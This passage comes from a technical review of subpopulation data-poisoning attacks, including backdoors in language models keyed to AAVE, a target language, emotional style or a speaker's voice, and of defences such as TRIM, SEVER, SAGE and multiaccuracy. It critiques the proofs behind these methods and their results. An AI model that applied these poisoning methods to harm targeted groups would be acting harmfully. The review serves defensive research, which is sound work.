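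Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, but their figures don't support this. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller one on AAVE in only three of the six poisoned runs. In four of the six, it scored lower than it had without poison. With the same 200 poisoned examples, its score fell from 35.1 in the small dataset to 2.4 in the large one, while the smaller model's score rose from 23.8 to 66.1. Diluting the poison can explain the drop but not the rise. The study gives no margins of error, and differences this erratic may mostly reflect chance in training.

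Two other models also gave mixed results. Mistral (7 billion parameters) gave more toxic replies to AAVE at every level of poisoning, with toxicity scores of 5.5 to 20.0, compared with 1.0 before poisoning. Qwen (1.5 billion parameters) barely changed until its training data contained 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, when its score reached 24.1. Qwen sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its scores.

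Toxicity scores can miss polite stereotyping, so Abbas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes in the replies. It found them in up to 72% of replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For Mistral, the share was 36% with four poisoned examples and 42% with 200 in the larger dataset, with no steady rise in between. Without a figure for unpoisoned Mistral, it is hard to tell how much of this share is due to the poisoning and how much to GPT-4o having been asked to look for stereotypes.

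The poisoned models also produced racial slurs on request, although the poison contained no slurs and the clean models had refused such requests. Abbas and colleagues see this as a sign that the poison weakened the models' safeguards. They note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so isolating the poison's effect requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone. They describe their clean models as pretrained, so it is unclear whether they made that comparison.

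How well the target matches real speakers is also unknown. ChatGPT's version of AAVE may be more uniform or exaggerated than what people write, and a model could learn to respond to that imitation. An attacker who wanted to harm Black users would miss those who write to a chatbot in standard English, and would affect other people who use some of the same forms.

### A language as the target group

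In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose the target by language. Their attacker is stronger than the one in the 2021 threat model because it trains the poisoned model and publishes it. The model responds to the target language with an insult to its speakers or a wrong answer. They call this a backdoor with the language as its trigger, but it is also a subpopulation attack on a group named in advance, because the users write ordinary sentences.

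With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked on more than 96% of inputs in two text-classification tasks, for each of seven languages, including German and Korean. Accuracy on English hardly changed, but that is weak evidence that other groups were unharmed. An attack on German, for example, might also affect Dutch speakers, since a model might treat the two languages alike.

The attack was much less reliable on new kinds of question. Wang and colleagues poisoned a Llama model on one set of common-sense questions and tested it on five others in the same language. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

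| Questions | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (the poisoned set) | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| School science | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| School mathematics | 63.0 | 49.7 |
| Social situations | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Everyday physics | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The attacker defined the target group as "prompts in French", but the model learned something closer to "prompts in French that resemble these questions". Every poisoned example had both properties, so the model could not determine from the training data which one mattered. The group an attack affects can therefore differ from the group the attacker intended, even when the attacker defined that group correctly. A more elaborate version of the attack raised the average over six question sets from 40.5% to 77.9% for French on the Llama model, but lowered it from 29.1% to 23.0% for Italian.

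### Are smaller languages more exposed?

In their study of poisoned pretraining text, Graf and colleagues argue that speakers of lower-resource languages (those with little text online) may be easier to target. In the attack they consider, someone posts comments on public web pages and waits for developers to collect them. The less text a language has online, the fewer comments the attacker needs to make up a given share of that text.

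If an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned pages into the training data, those pages make up 0.001% of a language with 100 million pages and 0.1% of a language with one million. These are the lowest and highest poison rates that Graf and colleagues tested. In their smallest model, the higher rate shifted brand preferences about six times as much as the lower one.

They did not test the argument on any lower-resource language. Their brand comparisons were in English, and their data pipeline kept only pages that a language detector rated as probably English. The main tests in *BadLingual* do not cover lower-resource languages either, since German, French and the other languages it used all have plenty of text online.

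This argument could fail. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as it did in the 250-document backdoor experiments, then 1,000 pages would do about as much harm in a small language as in a large one. A model trained on many languages might also carry over what it learned from clean English text to the small language. But a small language has less clean text to contradict the poison. Training the same multilingual model with equal numbers of poisoned pages in a large and a small language would resolve much of this uncertainty.

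### Locating a named target inside the model

In all these studies the attacker starts by naming the target group, such as a task, dialect or language. In a few others the attacker also uses the model's internal representation, but only after naming the target. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes an attack on prompts written in an emotional style. This group also resembles a cluster, because in a clean model emotional texts occupied a clearly separate region of the representation, while the same texts rewritten without emotion mostly overlapped with ordinary ones.

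In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) start with a named concept and find a direction for that concept in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They then edit the model's weights instead of poisoning its training data.

An attacker who controls the training can also make a target easier for the model to recognise. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) attacked speech models so that they misbehaved for a single person's voice rather than a group's. They first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then taught it the unwanted behaviour. This made the attack more selective than equally long training without the first step. With the transcription model Whisper, the attack worked on 90.2% of new recordings of the target and was also triggered by 1.7% of recordings of other people. The result fits the mammogram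 experiments, where wrong labels did concentrated harm only to groups that the network could recognise.

None of the language-model studies discussed here compares targets chosen by cluster with targets chosen by name.

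## Five data-cleaning defences and a proof of their limits

In nearly all the experiments on census records, photographs and text, the developer trained on every example they had collected. A more careful developer would first run a filter to delete suspicious examples. In their 2021 paper, Jagielski and colleagues tested five such filters against their own attack and proved that, for one kind of model, no filter can be reliable.

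### How the filters choose what to delete

TRIM deletes the examples that the model fits worst. The developer estimates the number of poison points, m, trains a model on all N examples, and ranks the examples by their loss. The developer then trains a new model on only the N − m examples with the lowest loss, uses it to rank all N examples again, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. ILTM, from a different paper, becomes the same procedure when both are extended to models such as neural networks, so Jagielski and colleagues tested them as a single defence.

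SEVER uses gradients, the changes in the parameters that each example calls for. Write **g**ᵢ for the gradient of example i, **ḡ** for the average gradient, and **v** for the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each example gets the score

$$s_i=\big((\mathbf{g}_i-\bar{\mathbf{g}})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)^2$$

SEVER deletes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats. The method is based on the idea that a few poison points can change a model only if they push it strongly in the same direction.

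Spectral signatures uses the same kind of score, but computes it from the outputs of a network layer instead of gradients. Activation clustering splits the last-layer outputs of each class into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. Both methods were designed for backdoor attacks, in which the poison images share a trigger and tend to clump together. Activation clustering splits even a class without poison into two clusters, so a developer who always deletes the smaller one will always lose some clean data.

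### The 2021 tests

Jagielski and colleagues told TRIM and SEVER exactly how many poison points there were, to show the filters at their best. A real developer wouldn't know this number. The table gives target damage in percentage points for the most damaged clusters on the small UTKFace model, which predicts gender from photographs. (The undefended figures differ slightly from those in the main experiments, probably because they come from separate training runs.)

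| Clusters attacked | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1, α = 2 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Cluster 2, α = 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Cluster 3, α = 2 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Cluster 4, α = 2 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average of four, α = 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Average of four, α = 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Average of four, α = 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

TRIM removed all the damage from one cluster and none from another. Jagielski and colleagues reasonably conclude that the filters are inconsistent, but the averages are better than that suggests. SEVER lowered the damage in 11 of the 12 attacks and TRIM in nine. The rise from 24 to 26 points on the fourth cluster is also small, equal to about one extra mistake in a typical cluster of a few dozen test faces.

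TRIM did much worse on film reviews. At α = 2, it didn't reduce the damage at all on the small version of BERT and reduced it by only about 8% on the fully retrained one.

Jagielski and colleagues tried the two backdoor filters on the most damaged cluster for each model.

| Data and filter | α | Poison found | Training data deleted | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 1 | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
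| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 1 | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 2 | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 2 | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering removed every poison point but hardly helped. It deleted about 1,800 of the 7,000 training photographs, though the attack had probably added only a few dozen. With the poison gone, the remaining 18.8 points of damage must come mostly from the loss of clean photographs. The filter also left the error rate outside the cluster 3.8 points higher than the clean model's, whereas undefended attacks of this size on the same model had raised it by only about 0.3.

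On film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than chance. Deleting 15% of the data at random would remove about 15% of the poison, and the filter removed 13.3%.

### How a filter can delete the clean points

TRIM relies on poisoned examples having a high loss. If the attack has already made the model fit those examples, their loss is low, and the correct examples look like the poison because their loss is high.

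Jagielski and colleagues show this with a small artificial dataset of three groups of 20 points. The attacker adds 30 mislabelled points to one group, so 30 of its 50 labels are wrong. A logistic regression model trained on this data favours the wrong label for that group, so the 20 correct points have a higher loss than the 30 poison points. TRIM then deletes real data and keeps poison, which makes the next model even more wrong. The researchers report similar results for SEVER.

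A larger attack should therefore be harder to filter, because the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones. The face results don't fully follow this pattern, since TRIM removed a larger share of the damage at α = 2 than at α = 1. The small face model trains only its last layer, so it can't easily fit one cluster separately from the rest, and correctly labelled faces nearby may have kept the loss on the poisoned points high.

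### Only clusters were tested

These tests targeted only cluster groups, so they can't show whether attacks on clusters survive filtering better than attacks on attribute groups.

The answer may well depend on the filter. The members of an attribute group are often scattered among correctly labelled people, so a model is less likely to learn their wrong labels. The poison would then keep a high loss, and TRIM should find it more easily. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for groups of examples that differ from the rest, so they should detect poison from a single cluster more easily than poison spread over the whole feature space. Both predictions are guesses. Jagielski and colleagues could have tested them by running the filters on the attacks they had already made on the same face model against groups defined by race and age.

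### The impossibility theorem

The proof in the 2021 paper concerns an idealised dataset and learner. Every example in the dataset belongs to exactly one of k groups. Each group has its own share of the data and its own probability that a member is labelled 1 rather than 0.

The learner has access to each example's group and assigns one label to the whole group. It is completely locally dependent, so only the training labels inside a group affect the label it assigns there. It also minimizes training error, so it picks the group's majority label.

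For any dataset of n examples, the theorem states that an attacker can add at most n/k points and make the learner keep its original answers with a probability below one half. The proof has four steps:

1. If k groups share n examples, the smallest group has at most n/k members.
2. The attacker copies every member of that group and reverses the label on each copy.
3. The poisoned data would look the same if the original labels were correct and the copies were poison, or if the copies were correct and the originals were poison.
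4. The learner has no information that separates these two cases, so it can't be right more than half of the time in both.

A filter has the same problem as the learner. It may detect that the group contains contradictory labels, but it cannot determine from the data which half to delete.

Jagielski and colleagues list several methods that fit the description, including mixture models, k-nearest neighbours (which gives a new input the most common label among the closest training examples) and linear models with more parameters than they need. For neural networks, a proof exists only for some shallow, wide ones, and only when the label noise is not too large. Researchers originally studied those networks because they resist noise. A majority vote within each group corrects a few scattered errors, but it gives the whole group the wrong answer once most of its labels are wrong.

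### Two slips in the proof

Contrary to the printed proof, one reversed copy of each member is not enough to flip the learner's decision, because it only creates a tie. If the smallest group has 12 members, all labelled "low", the attacker's 12 copies bring the count to 12 "low" and 12 "high". A learner that breaks ties at random then keeps its old answer with a probability of exactly one half.

One more poison point fixes this. The attacker doesn't need it if the group already contains a label that differs from the rest. For example, if the group has 11 "low" labels and one "high", adding 12 points labelled "high" gives 13 "high" labels against 11 "low".

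The other slip is in a refinement for groups of unequal size. Let γ be the smallest group's expected share of the data. (The paper's symbol for this share is α, which has nothing to do with the poisoning ratio.) The group has γn members on average, but the number varies by chance. The refinement says that fewer than 2γn poison points are enough with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−γn/2). It relies on a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count is likely to stray from its average. The usual form of the bound gives a weaker guarantee:

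$$\Pr[\text{group has more than }2\gamma n\text{ members}]\;\le\;e^{-\gamma n/3}$$

The paper's example has n = 1,000, γ = 0.01 and k = 5. The group should have about 10 members, so the attacker prepares 20 poison points, compared with 200 under the n/k rule. Jagielski and colleagues put the probability of success at 99.3%, but the standard bound guarantees only about 96.4%. These bounds are cautious, so the true probability is still above 99%, and neither slip affects the main conclusion.

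### A version for any group

The 2021 theorem covers only attacks on the smallest group, which may not be the one the attacker cares about. Gupta and colleagues extended it in 2024 to any group in the mixture, with an attacker who flips existing labels instead of adding points. They proved that 2γn flips cause misclassification with probability 1 − exp(−9γn/5), where γ is now the chosen group's share.

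This budget is odd because a group with an expected γn members doesn't usually have 2γn labels to flip. In a group of 10, the theorem allows 20 flips, although six would already give the wrong label a majority. The budget is this large because the proof allows for a group up to four times its expected size, then takes half of that. An attacker who can edit the labels can count the members and flip just over half.

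The theorem requires complete local dependence. Gupta and colleagues also define a looser version, in which the learner's predictions for one member may differ slightly from its predictions for the whole group. They expect the same argument to hold roughly for this version, but they don't prove it.

### Which kind of group fits the theorem

The theorem assumes that the model already divides the data into groups and that the attacker knows the division, so it doesn't show how an attacker should define a group. Clusters from the model's last layer fit this assumption better than most attribute groups do. K-means puts every input in exactly one cluster, and the network computes similar features for inputs in the same cluster, so it tends to give them similar answers.

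Attribute groups can fail both of the theorem's conditions. Some overlap, as the groups of internet comments did. Combinations such as race and age band divide people without overlap, but the model may not treat each combination as a unit. BERT Tiny lost hardly any accuracy on harmless comments about Buddhists when most of their labels were wrong, whereas a locally dependent learner would have got the whole group wrong. BERT Medium behaved much more like a locally dependent learner. How well an attribute group fits the theorem therefore depends on the model as well as the attribute.

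Clusters fit the theorem better than attribute groups do, but neither fits it well. The attacker finds clusters in a surrogate network, and the victim's network may divide the data differently. The theorem's groups are also completely independent, whereas the experiments on linear models showed that neighbouring clusters influence each other. If every cluster were locally dependent, α = 2 would be more than enough to make the model wrong about nearly all of an attacked cluster, but even the most damaged clusters of photographs fell well short of that on average.

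### Clean validation data

Jagielski and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only defences that run without human input. A person looking at a photograph of a bearded man labelled "woman" can tell that the label is wrong. Such a check is much harder for census records, where an unexpectedly high income isn't visibly a mistake.

They suggest a varied validation set with carefully checked labels and annotations. The developer would measure accuracy on each group and investigate any that does unusually badly. This takes a lot of work, and it requires the developer to know which groups an attacker might choose. A developer would easily think to check age bands but could miss a cluster such as older men in dim light.

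A developer could also cluster the validation set and measure accuracy on each cluster, which requires correct labels but no annotations. But the attacker's cluster may not match any of the developer's, and if its members were spread evenly over several of these, each would show only a small drop in accuracy.

### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They prove that any attack that works well enough leaves evidence that a statistical test can find.

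Their test uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single answer. For an input x and a possible label y, the method calculates a p-value, the share of examples at least as unusual as x would be with label y. The set contains every label with a p-value above a threshold ε. If the order of the examples carries no information, the set includes the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε.

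The developer calculates p-values once with a dataset D that is known to be clean and once with the suspect dataset P, and then combines them:

$$p_\cap(x)=\max_y\,\min\{\,p_D(x,y),\;p_P(x,y)\,\}$$

When this number is no higher than ε, no label is plausible under both datasets. Suppose the clean data give a face p-values of 0.60 for "man" and 0.01 for "woman", and the suspect data give 0.02 and 0.55. The smaller p-value is 0.02 for "man" and 0.01 for "woman". The larger of these two is 0.02, so a test with ε = 0.05 flags the face. If the two datasets are independent and neither is poisoned, the test flags a face with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% here.

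Three assumptions explain how this proof and the impossibility theorem can both be true. The most important is that the developer has clean data for comparison. In the impossibility proof, the learner has only the poisoned set, and a trustworthy reference would let it identify the original labels.

Esfandiari and colleagues also study a different kind of attacker, one who alters existing examples, usually by adding a trigger. They exclude attackers who add new examples because, they argue, a dataset that suddenly grew would look suspicious. In the 2021 threat model, the attacker plants examples before the developer collects the dataset, so the developer has no earlier version to compare it with. Gupta and colleagues flip labels in place. This seems to fit the formal definition of a trigger attack, as a case where the input is left unchanged, but the 2025 experiments don't include it.

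Finally, the proof defines "effective" narrowly. An attack counts only if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean data and the only plausible label under the poisoned data. The two sets of plausible labels then have no overlap, which is the condition the test checks. Much of the guarantee therefore follows from the definition, and an attack that only makes the model unsure about a group can fall outside that definition.

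The experiments show the same dependence on how well the attack works. The table covers a patch backdoor at several strengths, with ε = 0.05, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Poisoned inputs the test missed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.0% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.4% |
| GTSRB | 87.8% | 27.5% |
| GTSRB | 99.98% | 1.7% |

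The test wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of clean inputs. But it missed nearly half of the poisoned inputs when the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded 69% of the time, and most subpopulation attacks succeed on less than 69% of their target group.

A test on *Witches' Brew* is more encouraging, because that attack, like a subpopulation attack, leaves the target image unchanged. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. The attack succeeded in 35% of trials, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 3%. They did not try the test on whole groups.

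### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

Some defences rely on clean reference data, which is expensive to collect, and they work much less well when some of that data is poisoned. *Meta-Sift*, introduced in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), was developed to address this problem. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite the earlier paper's results for five defences, all of which failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

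SAGE needs far fewer verified examples, but some of them must be confirmed poison. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. They first trained a network on a separate dataset to place images of the same class close together. SAGE then compares every other training image x with the 22 verified ones and calculates

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)}}$$

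Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poison and 0 if it is clean, sim is the similarity between two images in the network's feature space, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest images get. SAGE deletes x if the result is at least 0.5.

In an invented example with τ = 10, an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean images. Its score is about 0.67, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, its score would be about 0.21 and SAGE would keep the image.

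Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that each used 500 poison images to make a model misclassify a single CIFAR-10 image. SAGE found at least 480 of the poison images on average, deleted 1.5–2.0% of the training data, and held the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean. EPIC, a filter that drops examples with isolated gradients, did about as well at stopping *Witches' Brew* but deleted around 40% of the data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poison images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

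The same study also tested activation clustering against four backdoors. The defence cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89–94%, so it is unreliable against backdoors as well as subpopulation attacks.

Han and colleagues tested only attacks that alter the images and leave the labels correct. SAGE as published would probably handle label flipping, which changes only the labels, badly. Its score depends on the image alone, so it can't distinguish a mislabelled photograph of a bearded man from a correctly labelled one. If the verified poisons came from the attacked group, SAGE would tend to delete the group's clean members too. Comparing images only with others that have the same label might solve this, since bearded men would stand out among photographs labelled "woman".

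A version adapted in this way should work better against attacks on clusters than against attacks on attribute groups. Han and colleagues note that SAGE relies on poison images lying in related parts of the feature space, and that an attacker could evade it by making the images more varied. Poison images from a single cluster are similar by construction, whereas those aimed at everyone over 60 are already varied, and two verified examples would represent only a small part of them.

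### Legitimate members of unusual groups

A filter that looks for unusual examples can also flag legitimate ones that are merely rare. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested EPIC on datasets with under-represented groups. EPIC was effective against the poison, removing almost all of it in some tests, but it also removed legitimate members of small groups far more often than members of large ones. The study concludes that even a defence that deletes nothing can make minority groups harder for a model to learn, if it works by limiting how much the model learns from unusual examples.

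These deletions can cause the damage the attacker wanted. If a filter removes the clean members of a small group along with the poison, the model has fewer correct examples of that group to learn from. Because the group is small, the resulting errors barely change overall accuracy, just as in a subpopulation attack. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that defences may mistake harmless differences between groups for an attack, and recommend reporting a defence's performance for each group separately.

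A filter that covers less of the data's normal variety can delete many more clean images. When Han and colleagues took SAGE's verified clean images evenly from all ten classes, SAGE deleted about 200 clean images. When they picked the verified images at random, so that some classes could have few or none, it deleted 1,500 to 2,200. They balanced the verified images only by class, so an unusual group within a class could also lose many clean images if none of the verified images came from it.

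Group annotations let a filter compare each person with their own group instead of with everyone. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that evades SEVER because its poison points lie close to the clean data of the class they are labelled with. However, these points stand out among members of that class who share their group, such as women with high incomes. The paper's defence therefore searches for abnormal examples separately within each combination of group and class. This should make it less likely to delete examples just because their group is rare, but only for groups that the developer has recorded in the data.

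## A defence that protects a list of named groups

The defence in *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) leaves poisoned data in the training set and limits how far its effects spread, whereas data-cleaning filters are meant to find and delete the poison. The developer lists the groups to protect, such as white women or Black men. Bad data outside a listed group should then hardly change the model's average prediction for that group.

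The approach suits data in which some groups or sources are less reliable than others. Hu and colleagues mention surveys that some groups answer less truthfully, and websites that are less trustworthy than the rest. An attacker may also control only one source, whose records come mostly from one kind of person.

### The guarantee

Let f(x) and g(x) now be the probabilities, between 0 and 1, that the clean and the poisoned model assign to the positive label. The filter function F again picks out the group, and n is the number of clean training records. The guarantee is

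$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))\,F(x)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\text{corruption inside the group}}{n}+\varepsilon$$

where E is the average over the whole population and ε is a small error. The corruption is the change in the group's number of positive labels, plus the number of records the attacker adds to the group or removes from it. A flipped label therefore counts once, and an added record with a positive label counts twice.

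Dividing both sides by the group's share of the population gives the change for its members. Suppose a group makes up 10% of 10,000 records and the attacker flips 50 of its labels. The first term is 0.005, so the group's average prediction can move by 5 percentage points. An ε of 0.001 adds one more point.

Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, as Hu and colleagues show with a crude learner. It outputs either a model that always predicts 0 or one that always predicts 1, whichever makes fewer training errors. Half of the population has the label 0 and half has the label 1. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 502 zeros and 498 ones, so the learner picks "always 0". If the attacker changes three of the zeros to ones, the learner switches to "always 1". Everyone whose true label is 0 now gets a wrong prediction. The average prediction for people with the label 1 also changes from 0 to 1,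 although the attacker altered none of their records. Overall accuracy stays at about 50%, so tracking it would not reveal the attack.

A developer with a few separate groups could train one model for each. With many overlapping groups, this becomes impractical, and each model would learn from much less data.

### Multiaccuracy

Hu and colleagues take their solution from research on fairness. A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction for every group on a list is close to that group's average label. If 30% of the white women in the data earn more than $50,000, the model's probabilities for white women must average about 0.30. On the training records, with labels y of 0 or 1, the condition for each group is

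$$\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-y_i\big)F(x_i)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

The guarantee holds because a multiaccurate model's average prediction for a group nearly matches the group's average label in the training data. If the attacker left the group alone, that average label is the same in the clean and poisoned data, so models trained on each must give the group nearly the same average prediction. If the attacker flipped some of the group's labels, the average predictions can differ by about as much as the average labels do.

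This argument covers only the training records. Extending it to new people usually requires a random sample, and poisoned data isn't one. Hu and colleagues handle this by limiting how many different models their algorithm can produce. With enough clean records, the sample averages are close to the population averages for every one of these models, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker steers the algorithm towards.

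### Correcting a trained model

The algorithm works on top of any learning method:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each listed group, add up the differences between predictions and labels, and divide by the number of training records.
3. If every result lies between −ε and ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a group outside this range. Subtract ε from every member's prediction if the group's predictions are too high, or add ε if they are too low. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
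5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that a group with 35% of the records has predictions that average 3.4 percentage points too high. The result in step 2 is 0.35 × 0.034 = 0.0119, which is outside the range. Subtracting 0.01 from each member's prediction lowers the result to 0.0084, so the algorithm stops correcting this group.

Because groups can overlap, correcting one may disturb another, but the process always ends. Each correction lowers the model's mean squared error on the training data by at least ε². That error starts at 1 or less, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections.

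### An attack from outside the group

Hu and colleagues tested their defence on an attack that takes none of its poison from inside the target group, whereas the attribute and cluster attacks of 2021 take all of theirs from there. The attack combines the two ways of defining a group, using attributes to define the target and clusters to decide where to put the poison.

In the main example, the target is white women, and the attacker may add only records of white men. The attacker runs k-means on a separate set of census records and keeps the clusters that contain a minimum number of white women. The attacker then takes the low-income white men from these clusters, relabels them as high earners and adds up to eight copies of each to the training set. These men resemble the women in other respects, perhaps in occupation or working hours, so a model that learns to predict high incomes for these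 men may do the same for the women.

An attacker might choose this route if the developer checks the target group's records carefully. Every record of a white woman in the training set is genuine, so a search for wrong labels among them would find nothing.

The data were 20,667 records from Louisiana in 2018, taken from Folktables, a modern version of Adult. In these records, 33% of people earned more than $50,000. The next table shows how much too high the predictions for white women were on test data, using the quantity from step 2 in hundredths. White women make up about 35% of the records, so multiplying each figure by about three gives the average error per white woman in percentage points.

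| Method | No poison | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Accuracy on white women, before → after 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 73% → 78% |
| With label cleaning | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 71% → 78% |
| Robust logistic regression | 8.06 | 7.95 | 7.94 | 7.91 | 7.88 | 76% → 75% |
| Hu and colleagues' algorithm | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 73% → 77% |

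Even the largest attack left the defence's error unchanged, as the theory predicts. Cleaning the labels, which relies on the labels of neighbouring records, helped at one copy but made things worse at two or more. The attack barely affected robust logistic regression, a method built to resist outliers, but that method's predictions for white women were already about 23 points too high before the attack.

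However, the attack was weak. It raised ordinary logistic regression's predictions for white women from about 0.4 points too high to 3.4 points too high. Accuracy on the group rose by five points, so the attack failed by the usual measure of target damage. The cut-off between "low" and "high" earners, which Hu and colleagues set on held-out data for the whole population, may explain this rise. If the poison raised most people's scores, the best cut-off would also rise, and the model would classify more white women as low earners, which most of them probably are.

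The experiment also doesn't show how much the clusters contributed. Hu and colleagues call the attack more precise than changing labels at random, but they don't compare it with adding the same number of outside records chosen without clustering. In a simpler test without clustering, they relabelled 70% of the low-earning white men in the training set. The error for white women rose from 0.15 to 1.14, nearly as much as with eight copies of the clustered poison. The comparison is rough because the two attacks use different amounts of poison. If the minimum number of white women per cluster is low, nearly every cluster will qualify, and the two attacks will choose much the same men.

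### Which models needed the defence

In the income tests, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network became more biased when data from outside the group was poisoned. The other two models, decision trees and XGBoost (which combines many trees), were robust even without the correction, and applying it did not change the decision trees. Hu and colleagues explain that a tree can split the data by race and sex, so bad labels for white men do not affect the branch for white women.

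In a tree like this, predictions for a group depend largely on that group's own training data, which protects the group from poison elsewhere but makes poison inside it very effective. Logistic regression instead applies the same weight for an attribute to everyone who has it, so errors spread between groups that share an attribute. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, wrong labels for mobile-phone users aged 18 to 29 affected both other mobile-phone users and landline users of the same age.

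The effect on unrelated groups also depended on the task. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, relabelling one group noticeably affected the others only when the model was logistic regression. Wrong labels for Black men affected other groups much less than wrong labels for white men did, because the data contains fewer Black men.

### What a correct average can hide

The guarantee covers a group's average prediction, so a model can satisfy it and still be wrong about many members. If half of a group are high earners, a model that predicts "low" for all the high earners and "high" for the other half has exactly the right average.

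The outside attack could exploit this because it concentrates poison in some clusters. Suppose 20% of white women resemble the poisoned men and get predictions 15 points too high, while the rest get correct ones. The average error is 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from every white woman's prediction makes the average correct, but predictions for the 20% are still 12 points too high, and predictions for the rest are now 3 points too low. Hu and colleagues measured only averages over whole groups, so their results can't show whether this happened.

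A correct average prediction limits a group's error rate more tightly when nearly all its members have the same label. If 5% of a group have positive labels and the predictions average 0.05, at most 10% of the members can have a prediction of 0.5 or more. Even if all of those predictions are wrong and the model misses every real positive, the error rate is at most 15%. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) prove a more general version in *Multiaccuracy*. Their list can contain any numerical test of an input, not only membership of a group. If one of the tests closely follows the true labels inside a group, multiaccuracy also limits that group's error rate. By this reasoning, clusters from a network's last layer, which tend to contain a single class, would gain more from the guarantee than attribute groups with mixed labels.

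*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that multiaccuracy is equivalent to learning with the lowest possible error from arbitrarily noisy labels, if the model may randomise its answers. That result concerns errors over the whole population. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) finds multiaccuracy alone too weak for the learning guarantees it studies. It recommends adding calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of all inputs given a probability of 0.3 are positive. The combination is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone. A stronger condition, multicalibration, requires calibration within every listed group, and Hu and colleagues say their method extends to it.

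### Poison inside a listed group

The defence guarantees almost no protection against the attacks that most studies test. For example, if a group has 120 of 10,000 training records and the attacker adds 120 records with wrong positive labels (α = 1), the corruption term is 240/10,000 = 0.024. This is twice the group's share of the data, so the group's average prediction could go from 0 to 1 without breaking the guarantee.

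The guarantee limits how far an attacker who poisons one group can shift the average prediction for each of the other listed groups, except where they overlap with the poisoned group.

Listing a group can make poison inside it more effective, because the algorithm compares predictions with the training labels, including those the attacker changed. For example, wrong labels on two thirds of the harmless comments about Buddhists barely affected Gupta and colleagues' smallest language model. If the developer had listed the group and used a small enough ε, the algorithm would have raised the average prediction for these comments to about 0.67, and most of them would probably have been classified as "toxic". Hu and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from the algorithm's steps.

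A better algorithm can't avoid this trade-off entirely. Hu and colleagues prove that any method with their guarantee must be multiaccurate, as long as it gets the average right for the whole population. The proof compares a dataset with two altered copies, one labelled all 0 and the other all 1. On the first copy, the method must predict close to 0 for everyone. Inside the group, the real data differs from this copy only by the group's positive labels, so the group's average prediction can't rise much above the share of those labels. Comparing the real data with the second copy shows in the same way that the average can't fall much below that share. The method's average prediction for each listed group must therefore stay close to the group's average label, even when an attacker wrote the labels.

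*Fairis* (2026) raises a similar concern for models that several parties train together. An adversary can exploit the rule for combining the parties' contributions if that rule accounts for fairness between groups.

### Adding clusters to the list

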